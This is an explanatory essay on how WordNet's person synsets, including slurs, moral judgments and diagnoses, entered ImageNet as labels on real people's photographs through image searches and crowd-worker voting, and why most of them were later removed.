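# ImageNet's person categories: how WordNet's labels for people entered a machine learning dataset and were removed

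## What ImageNet and WordNet are, and where the person categories sat

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs that computer scientists at Princeton first presented in 2009. Researchers use it to train and test programs that recognise what is in a picture. The photographs were sorted into 21,841 categories taken from WordNet, a database of English words that psychologists and linguists, also at Princeton, began in 1985. Most of the categories were for things like apples, dogs and hot-air balloons, but 2,832 were for kinds of people. These included slurs, insults, diagnoses and moral judgments, each with photographs of real people. In 2021 the maintainers removed most of the person categories from the official dataset.

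One photograph in ImageNet shows a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat, with an arm around her pregnant stomach, and is labelled "snob". *Excavating AI*, a September 2019 essay by the scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, uses it as an example of a label that makes no sense. A person looking through the collection might ignore the label, but a program trained on the collection is trained to match it.

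### Labels, classifiers and pretraining

In supervised learning, a dataset is a set of examples, each paired with its answer. For pictures, the answer is a label, a word or phrase that someone attached to the picture. A classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a list its builders fixed beforehand.

In rough outline, training starts with the program computing a score for every label on the list for a given picture. If the picture's recorded label scored too low, the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, so that the label would score higher next time. This process repeats for every picture in the dataset, usually many times over. In Crawford and Paglen's example, after training on thousands of labelled pictures of each fruit, a model should be able to tell apples from oranges in new photographs.

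The model therefore learns to reproduce the pairing of picture and word, whether or not the pairing is true. This hardly matters for apples, because whoever attached the label could see the apple. But training also adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to label the sleeping woman "snob", using whatever her photograph happens to share with the others in that category.

Testing doesn't catch the problem either. Researchers hold back some of the labelled pictures, run the trained classifier on them and count how often its answer matches the recorded label, which the field calls the "ground truth". If the woman on the plane were among the test pictures, any answer other than "snob" would count as an error.

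Many people who train on ImageNet don't care about its labels. They use it for pretraining, which means training a model on a large general dataset and then adapting it to a narrower job. The adapted model usually keeps most of its weights and replaces only the last stage, which turns visual features into ImageNet's labels. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) lists object detection, human activity recognition, image captioning and estimating depth from a single photograph among the tasks that have benefited from this use of ImageNet. (Li Fei-Fei, Jia Deng and Olga Russakovsky, three of its five authors, had worked on ImageNet for years, so the paper is the maintainers' own account of their dataset.) A model pretrained on the person categories and then adapted to another job would no longer return the label "snob", but it would start that job with weights that had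 been trained to distinguish snobs from farmers.

### WordNet's synsets, glosses and hierarchy

According to *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993), WordNet was first planned as a tool for searching a dictionary by concept, since alphabetical order scatters words of similar meaning. The project, which had nothing to do with pictures, grew into a dictionary in its own right, with meanings as its entries.

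WordNet's basic unit is the synset, a set of synonyms that share one meaning. The word "board", for example, can mean a piece of timber or a group of people who meet for some purpose, so WordNet puts it in two synsets, {board, plank} and {board, committee}. The second word is enough for a reader who knows English to tell which meaning is intended. Miller and colleagues point out that a synset only marks that a concept exists and doesn't explain it.

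When no good synonym was available, the compilers added a short definition in brackets, called a gloss. For the "board" in "room and board", they wrote "a person's meals, provided regularly for money". At first they used glosses to separate one sense from another, but by the time of Miller (1995), most synsets in *WordNet* had one. Some glosses also include a usage note, such as "offensive".

ImageNet used each synset whole, so its labels are often lists of synonyms. The label for one kind of sled is "dogsled, dog sled, dog sleigh". Crawford and Paglen found a child in sunglasses under "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". Anyone who puts a photograph into a category attaches every word in the synset to it, including words that nobody would have chosen for that picture.

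WordNet links synsets through several relations, and the main one for nouns is "is a". Miller and colleagues place one synset below another if native speakers accept the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y". A chair is a kind of seat, a seat is a kind of furniture, and the chain continues up through furnishing to artifact. The relation goes only one way, since many seats aren't chairs, and it carries over from link to link, so a chair is also an artifact. Each synset inherits the features of the one above it and adds at least one of its own. These links form a tree, and any synset together with everything below it forms a subtree.

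The person subtree consists of the WordNet synset "person", number n00007846, and all its descendants. These include scuba divers and snobs. "Snob" belongs under "person" because native English speakers accept the sentence "A snob is a kind of person."

### The full dataset

According to ImageNet's website, the project was started because researchers needed a demanding common test for object recognition and far more labelled training pictures than anyone then had. WordNet provided a ready-made list of more than 80,000 noun synsets to find pictures for. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) introduced the dataset in *ImageNet* and aimed to illustrate most of the synsets with 500 to 1,000 photographs each. They took candidates from image search engines and paid online workers to check them.

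The first instalment of ImageNet had no subtree for people. The 2009 paper covers 5,247 synsets and 3.2 million images in 12 subtrees: mammal, bird, fish, reptile, amphibian, vehicle, furniture, musical instrument, geological formation, tool, flower and fruit. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024), a history of the dataset's versions, describes a 2010 release with 10,184 categories and about 9 million images, and a Fall 2011 version with 21,841 categories. The Fall 2011 version is usually called the full ImageNet, or ImageNet-21K. By then "person" was one of nine top-level branches, alongside others such as plant, animal, artifact and sport.

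Yang and colleagues count 14,197,122 images in the full dataset (Luccioni and Crawford give 35 fewer). The person subtree accounts for 2,832 of the 21,841 categories, or about 13%, and for roughly 8.3% of the images, or 1,177,284 by the maintainers' counts. Person categories averaged about 416 images each, compared with 650 across the whole dataset, but the largest held far more. Crawford and Paglen, who count 2,833 person categories, found 1,664 images under "gal", 1,662 under "grandfather", 1,643 under "dad" and 1,614 under "chief executive officer".

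### The challenge subset

When a computer vision paper reports a result "on ImageNet", it usually means on a much smaller subset of the dataset, with 1,000 categories. The ImageNet team used this subset for the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), a yearly competition it ran from 2010 to 2017. Entrants trained their programs on the labelled pictures, ran them on test pictures whose labels the organisers kept back, and sent in the programs' answers for scoring.

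According to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers chose the first year's categories by drawing synsets at random from those in ImageNet at the time, then removing by hand any that seemed too obscure. No category could be an ancestor of another, so the list could include "chair" or "seat" but not both. In 2011 they replaced 321 categories, partly because a new task required programs to mark where the object was in the picture, and something like a "New Zealand beach" has no clear edges. Smaller changes followed, and 639 categories appeared in all of the first five competitions.

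Only three of the subset's 1,000 categories are for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. If the person subtree had kept its share of the full dataset, there would have been about 130. Crawford and Paglen's statement that the subset left out the person category altogether is slightly inaccurate. Yang and colleagues name the three, ImageNet (2021) counts 997 of the 1,000 categories as something other than people, and Crawford's later article with Luccioni also gives three.

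| | Full ImageNet (Fall 2011) | Challenge subset (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | 21,841 | 1,000 |
| Images | 14,197,122 | 1,431,167 |
| Categories of person | 2,832 | 3 |
| Can one category contain another? | Yes | No |
| Official split into training and test pictures | No | Yes |

The subset has few person categories, but people still appear in its images, for example holding a fish or playing volleyball. Luccioni and Crawford cite a later count by the maintainers that found at least one face in 17% of the subset's images. These images are labeled with the name of the fish or the ball, and a classifier trained on the subset can return almost no labels for people.

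### Why few researchers looked at the person categories

By 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues were calling their contest, which used this subset, the standard benchmark for large-scale object recognition. It had drawn entrants from more than fifty institutions. The best-known earlier contest of this kind had 20 categories of object. The most famous result came in 2012, on a test that had three categories of person. AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, cut the error rate to 16%, from about 25% for the leading programs of the year before. A program got five guesses per picture and failed only if all five were wrong. Much of the later excitement about neural networks goes back to that result.

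Most people also used the smaller set for pretraining. Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*, wrote that researchers used the full dataset less because it was complex and hard to access, and because they underestimated what it could add. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points to the overlapping labels and the lack of an official split, and puts the raw files at around 1.3 terabytes. Overlap causes problems when training an ordinary classifier, which expects one right answer per picture. A man can be both a grandfather and a chief executive officer, but if his photograph is labelled as only one of these, the training procedure treats the other as a mistake. The smaller set was also easy to obtain. Hugging Face's *imagenet 1k* download page offers the 2012 edition already split into 1,281,167 pictures for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000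 for testing, and describes it as the most commonly used subset of ImageNet.

Researchers did use the full dataset. Ridnik and colleagues compare their own method with earlier schemes for pretraining on it, including schemes for prominent models of the time. But a team could pretrain on all 21,841 categories, discard the model's final stage and publish a good score on the 1,000-category subset without anyone reading the list of person categories.

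Earlier research on bias in ImageNet mostly examined the challenge subset. Yang and colleagues describe one study that estimated the age and gender of the people in the challenge images, another that found models trained on those images made errors in line with racial stereotypes, and two that showed most of the images came from Europe and the United States. ImageNet's maintainers cite near-perfect scores on the challenge as a reason to turn to the larger collection. Crawford and Paglen, writing from outside the project, similarly observe that the person category rarely came up at technical conferences, although anyone could browse it online for most of a decade.

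The main dates run as follows.

- 1985: Psychologists and linguists at Princeton begin WordNet.
- 2009: Deng and colleagues present ImageNet. The person categories are in place by the version of Fall 2011.
- January 2019: The maintainers disable downloads of the full dataset and leave the challenge subset available.
- September 2019: Yang and colleagues announce their plan to filter the person categories on the 17th. *Excavating AI* bears the date of the 19th.
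- March 2021: ImageNet announces an updated full dataset without most of the person categories.

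## How WordNet sorted people

Psychologists in the 1980s had several theories about how people store words in memory. Miller and colleagues complain that researchers usually tested such a theory on fifty or a hundred words and left the rest of the language as "an exercise for the reader". WordNet's compilers wanted to test the theories on the whole common vocabulary of English, which includes a great many words for people, a lot of them unkind.

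### Who paid for WordNet, and where its words came from

The US Army Research Institute and the Office of Naval Research funded George Miller, the Princeton psychologist who led the project. His final report to the Army, *Natural Language Access to Intelligent Systems* (1991), describes two lines of work under the contract, one to teach people more words and the other to give computers a vocabulary they could use.

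Miller first proposed writing the definition of each word as a small computer program. This proved too ambitious, so the group compiled a database of words and their relations as a first step. As an example of its use, Miller described a computer that reads "It is an attack fighter" and then "The wings are aluminum". To connect the two sentences, the computer could look up in WordNet that one sense of "fighter" is a kind of airplane and that airplanes have wings. So from early on, Miller intended machines to draw conclusions from the links between words.

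In its work on teaching vocabulary, Miller's group showed children and college freshmen an episode from a film, then gave them a text about it with some unfamiliar words marked. Readers could get help with these words from a definition, a picture or another sentence that used the word. Pictures helped less than the group had expected, partly because they had to come from a commercial film. In follow-up experiments, definitions brought the right word to mind more often and faster than pictures did. People found a picture more informative only when the word was extremely concrete. The report on these experiments doesn't single out words for people. But by 1991 Miller, who led WordNet, had reported that pictures convey abstract words poorly, well before ImageNet's builders began attaching photographs to WordNet's nouns.

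Miller and colleagues credit two thesauruses from the 1970s as sources for WordNet's words, revisions of Rodale's *The Synonym Finder* and *Roget's International Thesaurus*. They aimed for about the coverage of a good college dictionary, and by 1993 they had about 57,000 nouns in 48,800 synsets. Some of the labels that ended up in ImageNet read like thesaurus entries. Crawford and Paglen found an image of a young man with a beer labeled "alcoholic, alky, dipsomaniac, boozer, lush, soaker, souse".

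### How a lexicographer entered a noun

WordNet's lexicographers typed their entries into text files, with the nouns divided by subject into 25 files. One file was for persons and another was for bodies and their parts. An entry started with the words of the synset. After these came the name of the synset above it, marked with an @ sign, and then a gloss in brackets if the lexicographer thought one was needed. In this notation, the start of the entry for "televangelist" would be:

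`{ televangelist, evangelist,@ }`

A program called the Grinder then checked the files for errors and added the link in the other direction, from "evangelist" down to "televangelist". The lexicographer therefore had to decide only once where a noun belonged.

The chain above "televangelist" runs up through "preacher", "clergyman" and "spiritual leader" to "person". Miller and colleagues cite it as one of the deepest in the person file, where most chains have three or four levels. "Shetland pony", by comparison, is eleven levels down. Because the person file has so few levels, most of the sorting happens at the headings just below "person".

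The compilers put two words in the same synset if one could replace the other in some context without making a true sentence false. This test ignores tone. If it's true that a man is an alcoholic, it's arguably also true that he is a souse, so a clinical word and an insult can share a synset. Miller jokes that ordinary dictionaries assume the reader "is not an idiot, a Martian, or a computer". WordNet's links made part of that assumption unnecessary, because a computer could follow them from "tree" to the right sense of "plant". But only someone who knew English could tell that "souse" is ruder than "alcoholic".

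Lexicographers could mark a synset as offensive in two ways. They could write a warning into the gloss, as in "offensive term for a person of German descent", or they could link the synset to a usage category. In *Taboo Wordnet*, Choo and Bond (2021) found 29 of these categories in WordNet 3.0, the 2006 version. Three concerned offence: "disparagement" with 40 synsets, "ethnic slur" with 12 and "obscenity" with 9. They call the tagging "fairly hit and miss". One slur for Japanese people was under "disparagement" but not under "ethnic slur", and the compilers had described one word as obscene in its gloss without tagging it as an obscenity. These gaps mattered in 2009, when ImageNet's builders looked for offensive synsets by searching the glosses.

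### The kinds of person noun

The table below sorts the person nouns into eight rough groups, which are for convenience and don't follow WordNet's own headings. The last column lists what you would need to know to decide whether a word fits someone.

| Kind | Examples | What settles whether the word fits |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation or pastime | trumpeter, hairdresser, intelligence analyst | What the person does |
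| Kinship | dad, grandfather | How the person is related to someone else |
| Nationality and ethnicity | Nigerian, Uzbek, Texan | Citizenship, birthplace or descent |
| Religion | preacher, televangelist, altar boy | Belief, or a role in a religious body |
| Sexuality | bisexual | Whom the person is attracted to |
| Diagnosis | schizophrenic, kleptomaniac | A clinician's findings |
| Moral verdict | hypocrite, snob, bad person | The person's conduct, and the speaker's standards |
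| Slur | Several terms for ethnic groups and for women | The same facts as a neutral word, plus the speaker's contempt |

Some nouns can both describe a person and judge them. "Spinster" gives a woman's marital status and disparages her for it. "Alcoholic" can be a doctor's diagnosis or a neighbour's insult. WordNet has no field for recording these distinctions. Miller and colleagues planned to link each noun to the attributes, parts and functions that set it apart from its neighbours, but by 1993 they had done so only for parts. Parts can distinguish a car from a sled but not a hypocrite from a hairdresser, so WordNet left that difference to the gloss.

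### Why "loser" differs from "trumpeter"

A trumpeter is someone who plays the trumpet. Two people can agree that she is a trumpeter and disagree about whether she is a good one. Miller points out that a good pencil writes easily and a good knife cuts well, so the standard for "good" depends on the noun. In the same way, a good trumpeter plays well, but the word "trumpeter" names only the activity.

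ImageNet's synset for "loser" was "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person". Calling someone a loser in this sense is a judgment about their life, not just a report that they lost a match. It requires some facts about the person's life and a view of what a successful life would be.

Philosophers call words like this thick terms. The usage goes back to Bernard Williams, who described courage, treachery and brutality as "thick" ethical concepts in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Calling an act brutal both describes and condemns it. "Good" and "right" are thin terms because they evaluate an act but convey very little about what happened.

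Philosophers have long disputed whether a thick term's description can be separated from its evaluation. R. M. Hare thought it could, so that "snob" would amount to a neutral description plus an expression of disapproval. John McDowell doubted it. He argued that someone who didn't grasp the outlook behind a thick term couldn't tell which new cases it applied to, because the cases have nothing in common except what a person with that outlook would recognize. If he is right, nobody could write a neutral checklist for spotting snobs. Hare's view allows such a checklist, but on both accounts, anyone who calls a person a snob has passed judgment on that person.

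Slurs are different because they usually have a neutral counterpart. The offensive words for a German, for example, apply to the same people as "German" does. Choo and Bond cite a proposal by the linguist Geoffrey Pullum that dictionaries should define such words neutrally and record the offence in a separate tag. This works for slurs against Germans but not for "slacker", which has almost no meaning left once the criticism is removed.

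Perhaps for this reason, dictionaries seldom put a warning on thick terms. Choo and Bond observe that words such as "idiot" and "slacker" normally have no usage label, and that readers learn they are insults only by understanding the definition. A search for warnings will therefore find some of the slurs but miss most of the words that judge people morally.

### What it means to put one noun under another

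Miller wrote in 1995 that a word's semantic relations determine its definition. A noun's position in WordNet is therefore part of its meaning, and each link from a noun to a broader one is a claim about what kind of thing the noun stands for.

Crawford and Paglen found a path in ImageNet, inherited from WordNet, that runs from "person" to "sensualist" to "bisexual". A sensualist is someone devoted to the pleasures of the senses. By the compilers' test, the second link is valid only if English speakers accept the sentence "A bisexual is a kind of sensualist." It's hard to see why they would, since whom somebody is attracted to has no bearing on how much they care about pleasure.

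One level down, under "bisexual", Crawford and Paglen found a slang term for bisexual people and two old medical words for intersex people, whose bodies don't fit the usual definitions of male or female. Since the links carry over, WordNet implied that being intersex is a way of being bisexual, and that both are ways of being a sensualist. A lexicographer probably confused two senses of "bisexual", which in biology can mean having the organs of both sexes. Synsets were supposed to prevent this kind of mistake. A usage note wouldn't have caught the problem, because "bisexual" isn't a slur and the fault is in the link that places it under "sensualist".

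Their other example is the human body, which they found under "natural object" and then "body". Its subcategories included "male body" and "female body", with another pair for adults. Crawford and Paglen conclude that the scheme assumes only male and female bodies are natural. That reads too much into the heading, because WordNet's "natural object" contrasts with "artifact" and means roughly "not made by people". But the scheme did have only two categories for bodies by sex, and it put the words for people who fit neither in another part of the hierarchy, under "sensualist".

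This placement was also a choice. In the 1993 papers, "body" and "natural object" are two of the 25 starting points from which every noun descends. The compilers later reorganised the top of the hierarchy under the single heading "entity", and by the version ImageNet used, they had moved "body" below "natural object". Miller and colleagues write of selecting the 25 starting points that "Different workers make different choices", and explain that they settled theirs by working out which adjectives can sensibly go with which nouns.

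Choo and Bond report that the English WordNet generally puts words with different connotations in different synsets, so the offensive terms for Germans have their own synset below "German". A lower synset is supposed to add a feature that distinguishes its members, as maples differ from other trees in their leaves and sap. But the people these terms insult don't differ from other Germans. The terms add only the speaker's attitude, which WordNet recorded as if it were a type of German. Choo and Bond suggest a new kind of link for such cases, which would mark two words as having the same meaning in different registers.

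Librarians had already had a similar dispute. The Library of Congress used to class books on homosexuality under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes". According to Crawford and Paglen, it changed this in 1972 after a long campaign by the American Library Association's Task Force on Gay Liberation. The campaigners objected to the classification rather than the books themselves, because the heading implied that homosexuality was abnormal and belonged with crime. "Sensualist" is a milder heading, but it also implies a judgment about the words listed under it.

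Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star give a general account of how this happens in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification systems from lists of diseases to the racial categories of apartheid. Whoever builds a classification has to decide which categories to include, where to draw the lines between them and what to do with cases that fit none of them. Each decision favours some point of view over another. Bowker and Star accept this, since no one can classify anything without making such decisions, but they worry that people stop seeing the decisions once a scheme is part of the equipment they work with. Crawford and Paglen go further and call every taxonomy political, and they take the South African case from Bowker and Star. The racial categories there looked like facts about people, but officials assigned people to them by criteria such as "appearance and general acceptance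 or repute", and reclassified many of them, some more than once.

WordNet's compilers had no such power over anyone, and they didn't intend their hierarchy as a theory of what exists. For a psychologist studying memory, an odd link under "person" was a small error among tens of thousands of links. It became more serious when others began using the hierarchy as a ready-made list of the kinds of things in the world.

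### The case for recording insults

Lexicographers have good reasons to record slurs, as WordNet did. People use these words, so a dictionary that left them out would misdescribe the language. It would also fail English learners, translators and courts, who need to be able to find out that an unfamiliar word is an insult. WordNet's compilers had a further reason, because they were modelling what a native speaker knows, and every native speaker knows some insults.

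Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and a dictionary entry mentions a word without calling anyone by it. The gloss "offensive term for a person of German descent" is a true statement about English, and a German reader can agree with it. Lexicographers can even use labels to defend the people a word insults. Choo and Bond quote the *American Heritage Dictionary*, which reserves "offensive" for words that are "not only insulting and derogatory, but a discredit to the user as well".

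Leaving the words out also makes it harder to reduce abuse. Choo and Bond built their resource to help detect offensive language online, and a program needs the offensive words to do that. They started from a list of 1,688 Japanese terms compiled by researchers in Japan. Those researchers wanted others to have the list for work on cyberbullying, but they couldn't publish it themselves, mainly because they didn't want their organisation associated with a dictionary of abuse.

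This defence of the entries is convincing. "Loser" belongs in a dictionary of English, and so do the slurs, preferably with better warnings than WordNet 3.0 gave them. It is less clear whether the defence also covers the hierarchy. A defender could say that the links are also reports of usage, since the test for each one is what native speakers would accept. That's fair for most links. English speakers do think a preacher is a kind of clergyman, and if they also think a cad is a kind of bad person, a dictionary may record it.

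But the defence only works where speakers actually think so, and hardly anyone thinks that bisexuals are a kind of sensualist. Other headings seem to be the compilers' own work. Choo and Bond found a synset called "unwelcome person", with "ingrate", "cad" and "sneak" among the words below it, nearly all of them insults. People say "cad", or used to, but "unwelcome person" sounds more like a category label. Miller and colleagues mention that they invented a few phrases to make sorting easier, and this may be one of them. The entry for "cad" records that English speakers look down on a certain sort of man, but the compilers can't attribute the decision to class him as unwelcome to usage, because they made it themselves.

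### What the later editions did

Princeton has mostly stopped work on WordNet. According to McCrae, Rudnicka and Bond, its last release was version 3.1 in 2011, a maintenance release that reduced the number of words. Any warnings in it are therefore at least fifteen years old, and such warnings go out of date. In *Obscenity, slurs, and taboo*, the linguist Allan defines a taboo as applying to a particular community at a particular time and in particular contexts.

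A separate group has continued the work as Open English WordNet, publishing a new edition every year since 2019. Its *Downloads* page summarises the changes in each edition. The change most relevant to offensive words came in 2022, when the editors added links and terms from Choo and Bond's *Taboo Wordnet*. ImageNet's maintainers had by then deleted their offensive categories, but adding offensive terms makes sense if the dictionary's purpose is to describe English.

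Choo and Bond marked 645 synsets as disparaging, obscene or an ethnic slur, while WordNet 3.0 had only 61 such tags. They matched the Japanese terms to synsets and checked English entries by hand against a list of swear words. They also marked everything below the headings "criminal", "unpleasant person" and "bad person" as disparaging. This efficiently caught thick terms that had no warning, but it relied on WordNet's original compilers having put the right words under those headings. It also marked words like "burglar", which plainly describes someone who has burgled a house.

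Since then the editors have worked more on gender than on insults. The notes for the editions after 2022 list no further changes to slurs or insults, but those for 2024 mention new gendered terms and the removal of gendered language. The programme of the Global WordNet Conference (2025) also includes *Remedying Gender Bias in Open English Wordnet*, by McCrae and others. The 2025 edition, published on 31 December, mainly moved proper nouns into a separate resource. This continues an attempt in the original WordNet, described by Miller and Hristea in *WordNet Nouns*, to distinguish classes such as "woman" from individuals such as Rosa Parks.

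None of these revisions affected the full ImageNet, because its builders had copied the person synsets and the links between them from Princeton's WordNet by 2011.

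## How dictionary nouns became labels on photographs

According to *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020), the Princeton linguist Christiane Fellbaum and her team had hoped to add one picture for each word in WordNet, in a collection called ImageNet, but gave up because there were too many words. Fei-Fei Li, who joined Princeton's computer science faculty in 2007, heard about the plan from Fellbaum and took over the name. Li wanted hundreds of pictures for each noun, so that a program could learn from them.

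### Why the builders wanted every noun

In 2009, most research on recognising objects dealt with a few common things, such as pedestrians, cars and faces, because pictures of them were easy to get. Deng and colleagues wanted a collection that also included rare things, so that researchers could try using what a program had learned about common objects to help it recognise rare ones. Researchers could also use WordNet's links between wholes and parts to teach a program which parts an object has. Deng and colleagues also hoped to help scientists who study human vision, partly because nobody knew which concepts pictures can illustrate, a question they called "much more complex than one would expect at first".

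These reasons for covering objects don't require pictures of hypocrites. But Deng and colleagues describe ImageNet as linked to all of WordNet's concrete nouns, and those include "hypocrite" because it refers to a person, who has a physical body, even though you can't see what makes someone a hypocrite.

WordNet also solved two problems that Deng and colleagues saw in an earlier project, the ESP game, in which two players looked at the same picture and typed words until they both came up with the same one. A word like "bank" is ambiguous, and people in a hurry type "bird" when they could have typed "sparrow". ImageNet's builders avoided both problems by starting from a specific meaning and looking for pictures of it. But the ESP game had a protection that ImageNet lacked, because two people had to come up with each label independently. Two strangers looking at a picture of a woman asleep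 on a plane would be unlikely to both type "snob".

### From synset to search query

For each synset, the builders' software sent every synonym to several image search engines, so the queries for one person category were "failure", "loser", "non-starter" and "unsuccessful person". The engines returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the builders added longer queries. If a word from the parent synset also appeared in the synset's gloss, the software added that word to the search term. WordNet's gloss for "whippet" starts "small slender dog of greyhound type", so the software also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". It then repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using translations from those languages' WordNets. ImageNet's slides list "ovejero alemán" and "pastore tedesco" for German shepherds.

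After the software had removed duplicates, the average synset had more than 10,000 candidate pictures. Deng and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the pictures from such searches showed the right thing. Yang and colleagues explain that search engines at the time couldn't analyse what was in a picture and went mostly by its caption or tags. So if a man had lost a tennis match, or a friend had made a joke on Flickr, a photo-sharing site that the team also searched, his photograph could become a candidate for "loser" without anyone asking him.

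### How workers voted on the pictures

The ImageNet team then had to remove the wrong pictures. According to *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2021), the team started with undergraduates, but Jia Deng calculated that they would need 19 years. The team also considered having a program do part of the sorting, but dropped the idea because the labels would then be only as good as the program. It eventually used about 49,000 workers from 167 countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

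In each task, a worker saw a set of candidate pictures, the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and selected the pictures that contained an example. The instruction on ImageNet's slides reads "Click on the good images." The builders wanted variety, so they encouraged workers to accept cluttered scenes and partly hidden objects. As Deng and colleagues describe the task, a worker who thought the category was an insult had no way to report it. She could only leave the pictures unclicked, which rejected each picture but left the category in place.

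Workers disagreed, especially about narrow categories. Almost anyone can recognise a cat, but six workers who looked at pictures for "Burmese cat" gave different answers. Five votes per picture would be too many for cats and might be just enough for Burmese cats, so the builders let the number vary. For every synset, they took a random sample of the candidates and had at least ten workers vote on each picture. From these votes they calculated how likely a picture was to be good, given the first few answers about it. Their figures for the two categories include these:

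| Votes on a picture | Probability that it is a good "cat" | Probability that it is a good "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The software then collected votes on each remaining picture until the probability reached a fixed threshold. If the threshold were 0.9, a picture would need two yes votes in a row to be accepted as a cat, but three to be accepted as a Burmese cat. For some synsets, no picture won a majority, which Deng and colleagues took as a sign that the concept was hard to illustrate with pictures. About 20% of the synsets in the 2009 version, including "two-year-old horse", had very few pictures.

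This rule is sensible for animals, but it measures how far workers agree, since the probabilities come from their votes. Deng and colleagues checked the result by asking a separate group of people to look at the pictures in 80 synsets, and found that 99.7% were correct. Russakovsky and colleagues later described this as an evaluation on the entire ImageNet, although the 80 synsets all came from the mammal and vehicle subtrees. The figure therefore doesn't measure accuracy in the person categories. A similar check on "snob" might not have helped much, because the checkers would have had only the same photographs to judge from.

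### The search for four words

ImageNet's builders made one attempt to keep offensive words out of the vocabulary. According to Yang and colleagues, in 2009 they dropped any synset whose gloss contained "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". This took little effort and caught synsets whose glosses labeled them as offensive, such as the offensive terms for Germans.

The four-word filter also missed other offensive terms. Synsets n10095420 and n10758337, which Yang and colleagues describe as a sexual slur and a gendered slur, were still in the dataset ten years later, presumably because their glosses contained none of the four words. Other synsets combined a polite word and a rude one under a neutral gloss, so the rude word came in with the polite one. The filter also wouldn't have matched a gloss whose only warning was "obscene", or a warning that the compilers had recorded only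 as a link to a usage category.

The search also missed words that both describe and judge a person, such as "snob", because dictionaries seldom mark them as offensive. It missed "bisexual" and "kleptomaniac" because they are ordinary words that need no warning, though they do harm when someone applies them to a stranger without evidence. The builders had checked whether lexicographers considered a word rude, which doesn't determine whether anyone should use it to label a photograph.

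### What a label claims about a person

A dictionary entry for "loser" describes how English speakers use the word but doesn't apply it to anyone in particular. ImageNet's builders copied the synset exactly, but they attached it to a photograph of a man, which made it a claim that he is a loser. A usage note in the gloss couldn't soften that claim, because a classifier returns only the words of the synset.

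Probably nobody involved meant to call him a loser. Someone wrote a caption, the software matched it to a query, a few workers clicked on the picture, and the builders published the labeled picture along with millions of others. But a classifier trained on the dataset learns to associate the picture with the label.

Using the noun "whippet" to label photographs does no harm, since the dog is visible, and a picture of a trumpeter usually contains a trumpet. But a worker deciding whether a man was a loser had only a definition, a Wikipedia link and the man's photograph.

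Deng and colleagues asked workers whether a picture contained an example of the synset, and they measured the precision of the answers. Precision makes sense only if the workers' answers can be right or wrong. A defender of the dataset could argue that ImageNet's labels are reports of which pictures people associate with a word. A collection of such reports would be useful for studying stereotypes, but Deng and colleagues didn't build or test ImageNet as one.

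Hanna and colleagues write that ImageNet's prejudiced assumptions "come directly from WordNet", which is true of the words and of links such as the one from "sensualist" to "bisexual". But WordNet has no photographs, so its compilers reported the word "loser" without calling any particular person one. ImageNet's builders and workers applied the words to photographs of people.

### How "Bahamian" got its pictures

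Yang and colleagues found many categories full of pictures even though their labels, such as "Bahamian", describe something a photograph can't show. The voting rule should have kept these categories nearly empty, because workers should disagree about whether such a label fits.

WordNet defines a Bahamian as a native or inhabitant of the Bahamas, which isn't something you can see in a face. Bahamians have a traditional costume, but they wear it only on special occasions. A software search for "Bahamian" would miss most photographs of Bahamians, because people rarely mention nationality when they caption everyday pictures. They are more likely to use the word for a picture of a festival, so the candidates would include too many costumes even before the workers voted. The workers would have no reason to say yes to a man in an office shirt, even if he was born in Nassau, so his photograph would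 be dropped. Most of them would say yes to a dancer in costume. Yang and colleagues found predominantly people in traditional costume in the finished category.

Every label in that category could be true, since the dancers may all be Bahamian, but the pictures leave out Bahamians who aren't in costume. A program trained on these pictures will probably learn to recognise the costume, so it would miss the man in the office shirt and might label a dancer from another country "Bahamian". Asking for more agreement among workers, as the builders did for difficult categories, doesn't fix this and may make it worse, because workers agree most about the most stereotyped pictures.

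Philanthropists don't wear distinctive clothing, and whether the word fits someone depends on what they have done with their money. But workers asked "Is there a philanthropist in this image?" are inclined to say yes, and Yang and colleagues think this let some pictures into the dataset on weak evidence. They also cite research by Matthew Kay and others, who found that people say yes more readily when a picture fits a stereotype.

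With thousands of candidate pictures, even a slight tendency to say yes can fill a category. Suppose workers have no idea who is a philanthropist, and each says yes to one picture in five at random. If a picture needs three yeses in a row, one in 125 gets in by chance, or 80 out of 10,000. If it needs five, only about three get in. So extra votes protect against guessing, as long as the workers guess independently. They help much less if the workers share an idea of what a philanthropist looks like, because they will then say yes to the same pictures, such as one of a man in a dinner jacket.

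"Debtor" is a worse label to get wrong, because it makes a claim about someone's finances. Anyone with a mortgage is a debtor, but nothing in their photograph shows it. In *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, Barber (2019) asks how a program could pick out a debtor except by "some kind of contextual cheat or built-in bias". A search for the word would probably turn up stock photographs, perhaps of people holding their heads over a pile of bills. A program trained on those might label anyone who looked worried a "debtor".

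The category "Ancient" was for people who lived in ancient times. Nobody can have photographed such a person, yet the category had at least 1,000 pictures. Yang and colleagues found that many of the pictures showed ancient objects, and that some workers had evidently not read the definition. ImageNet's slides mention a "definition quiz", presumably meant to prevent this.

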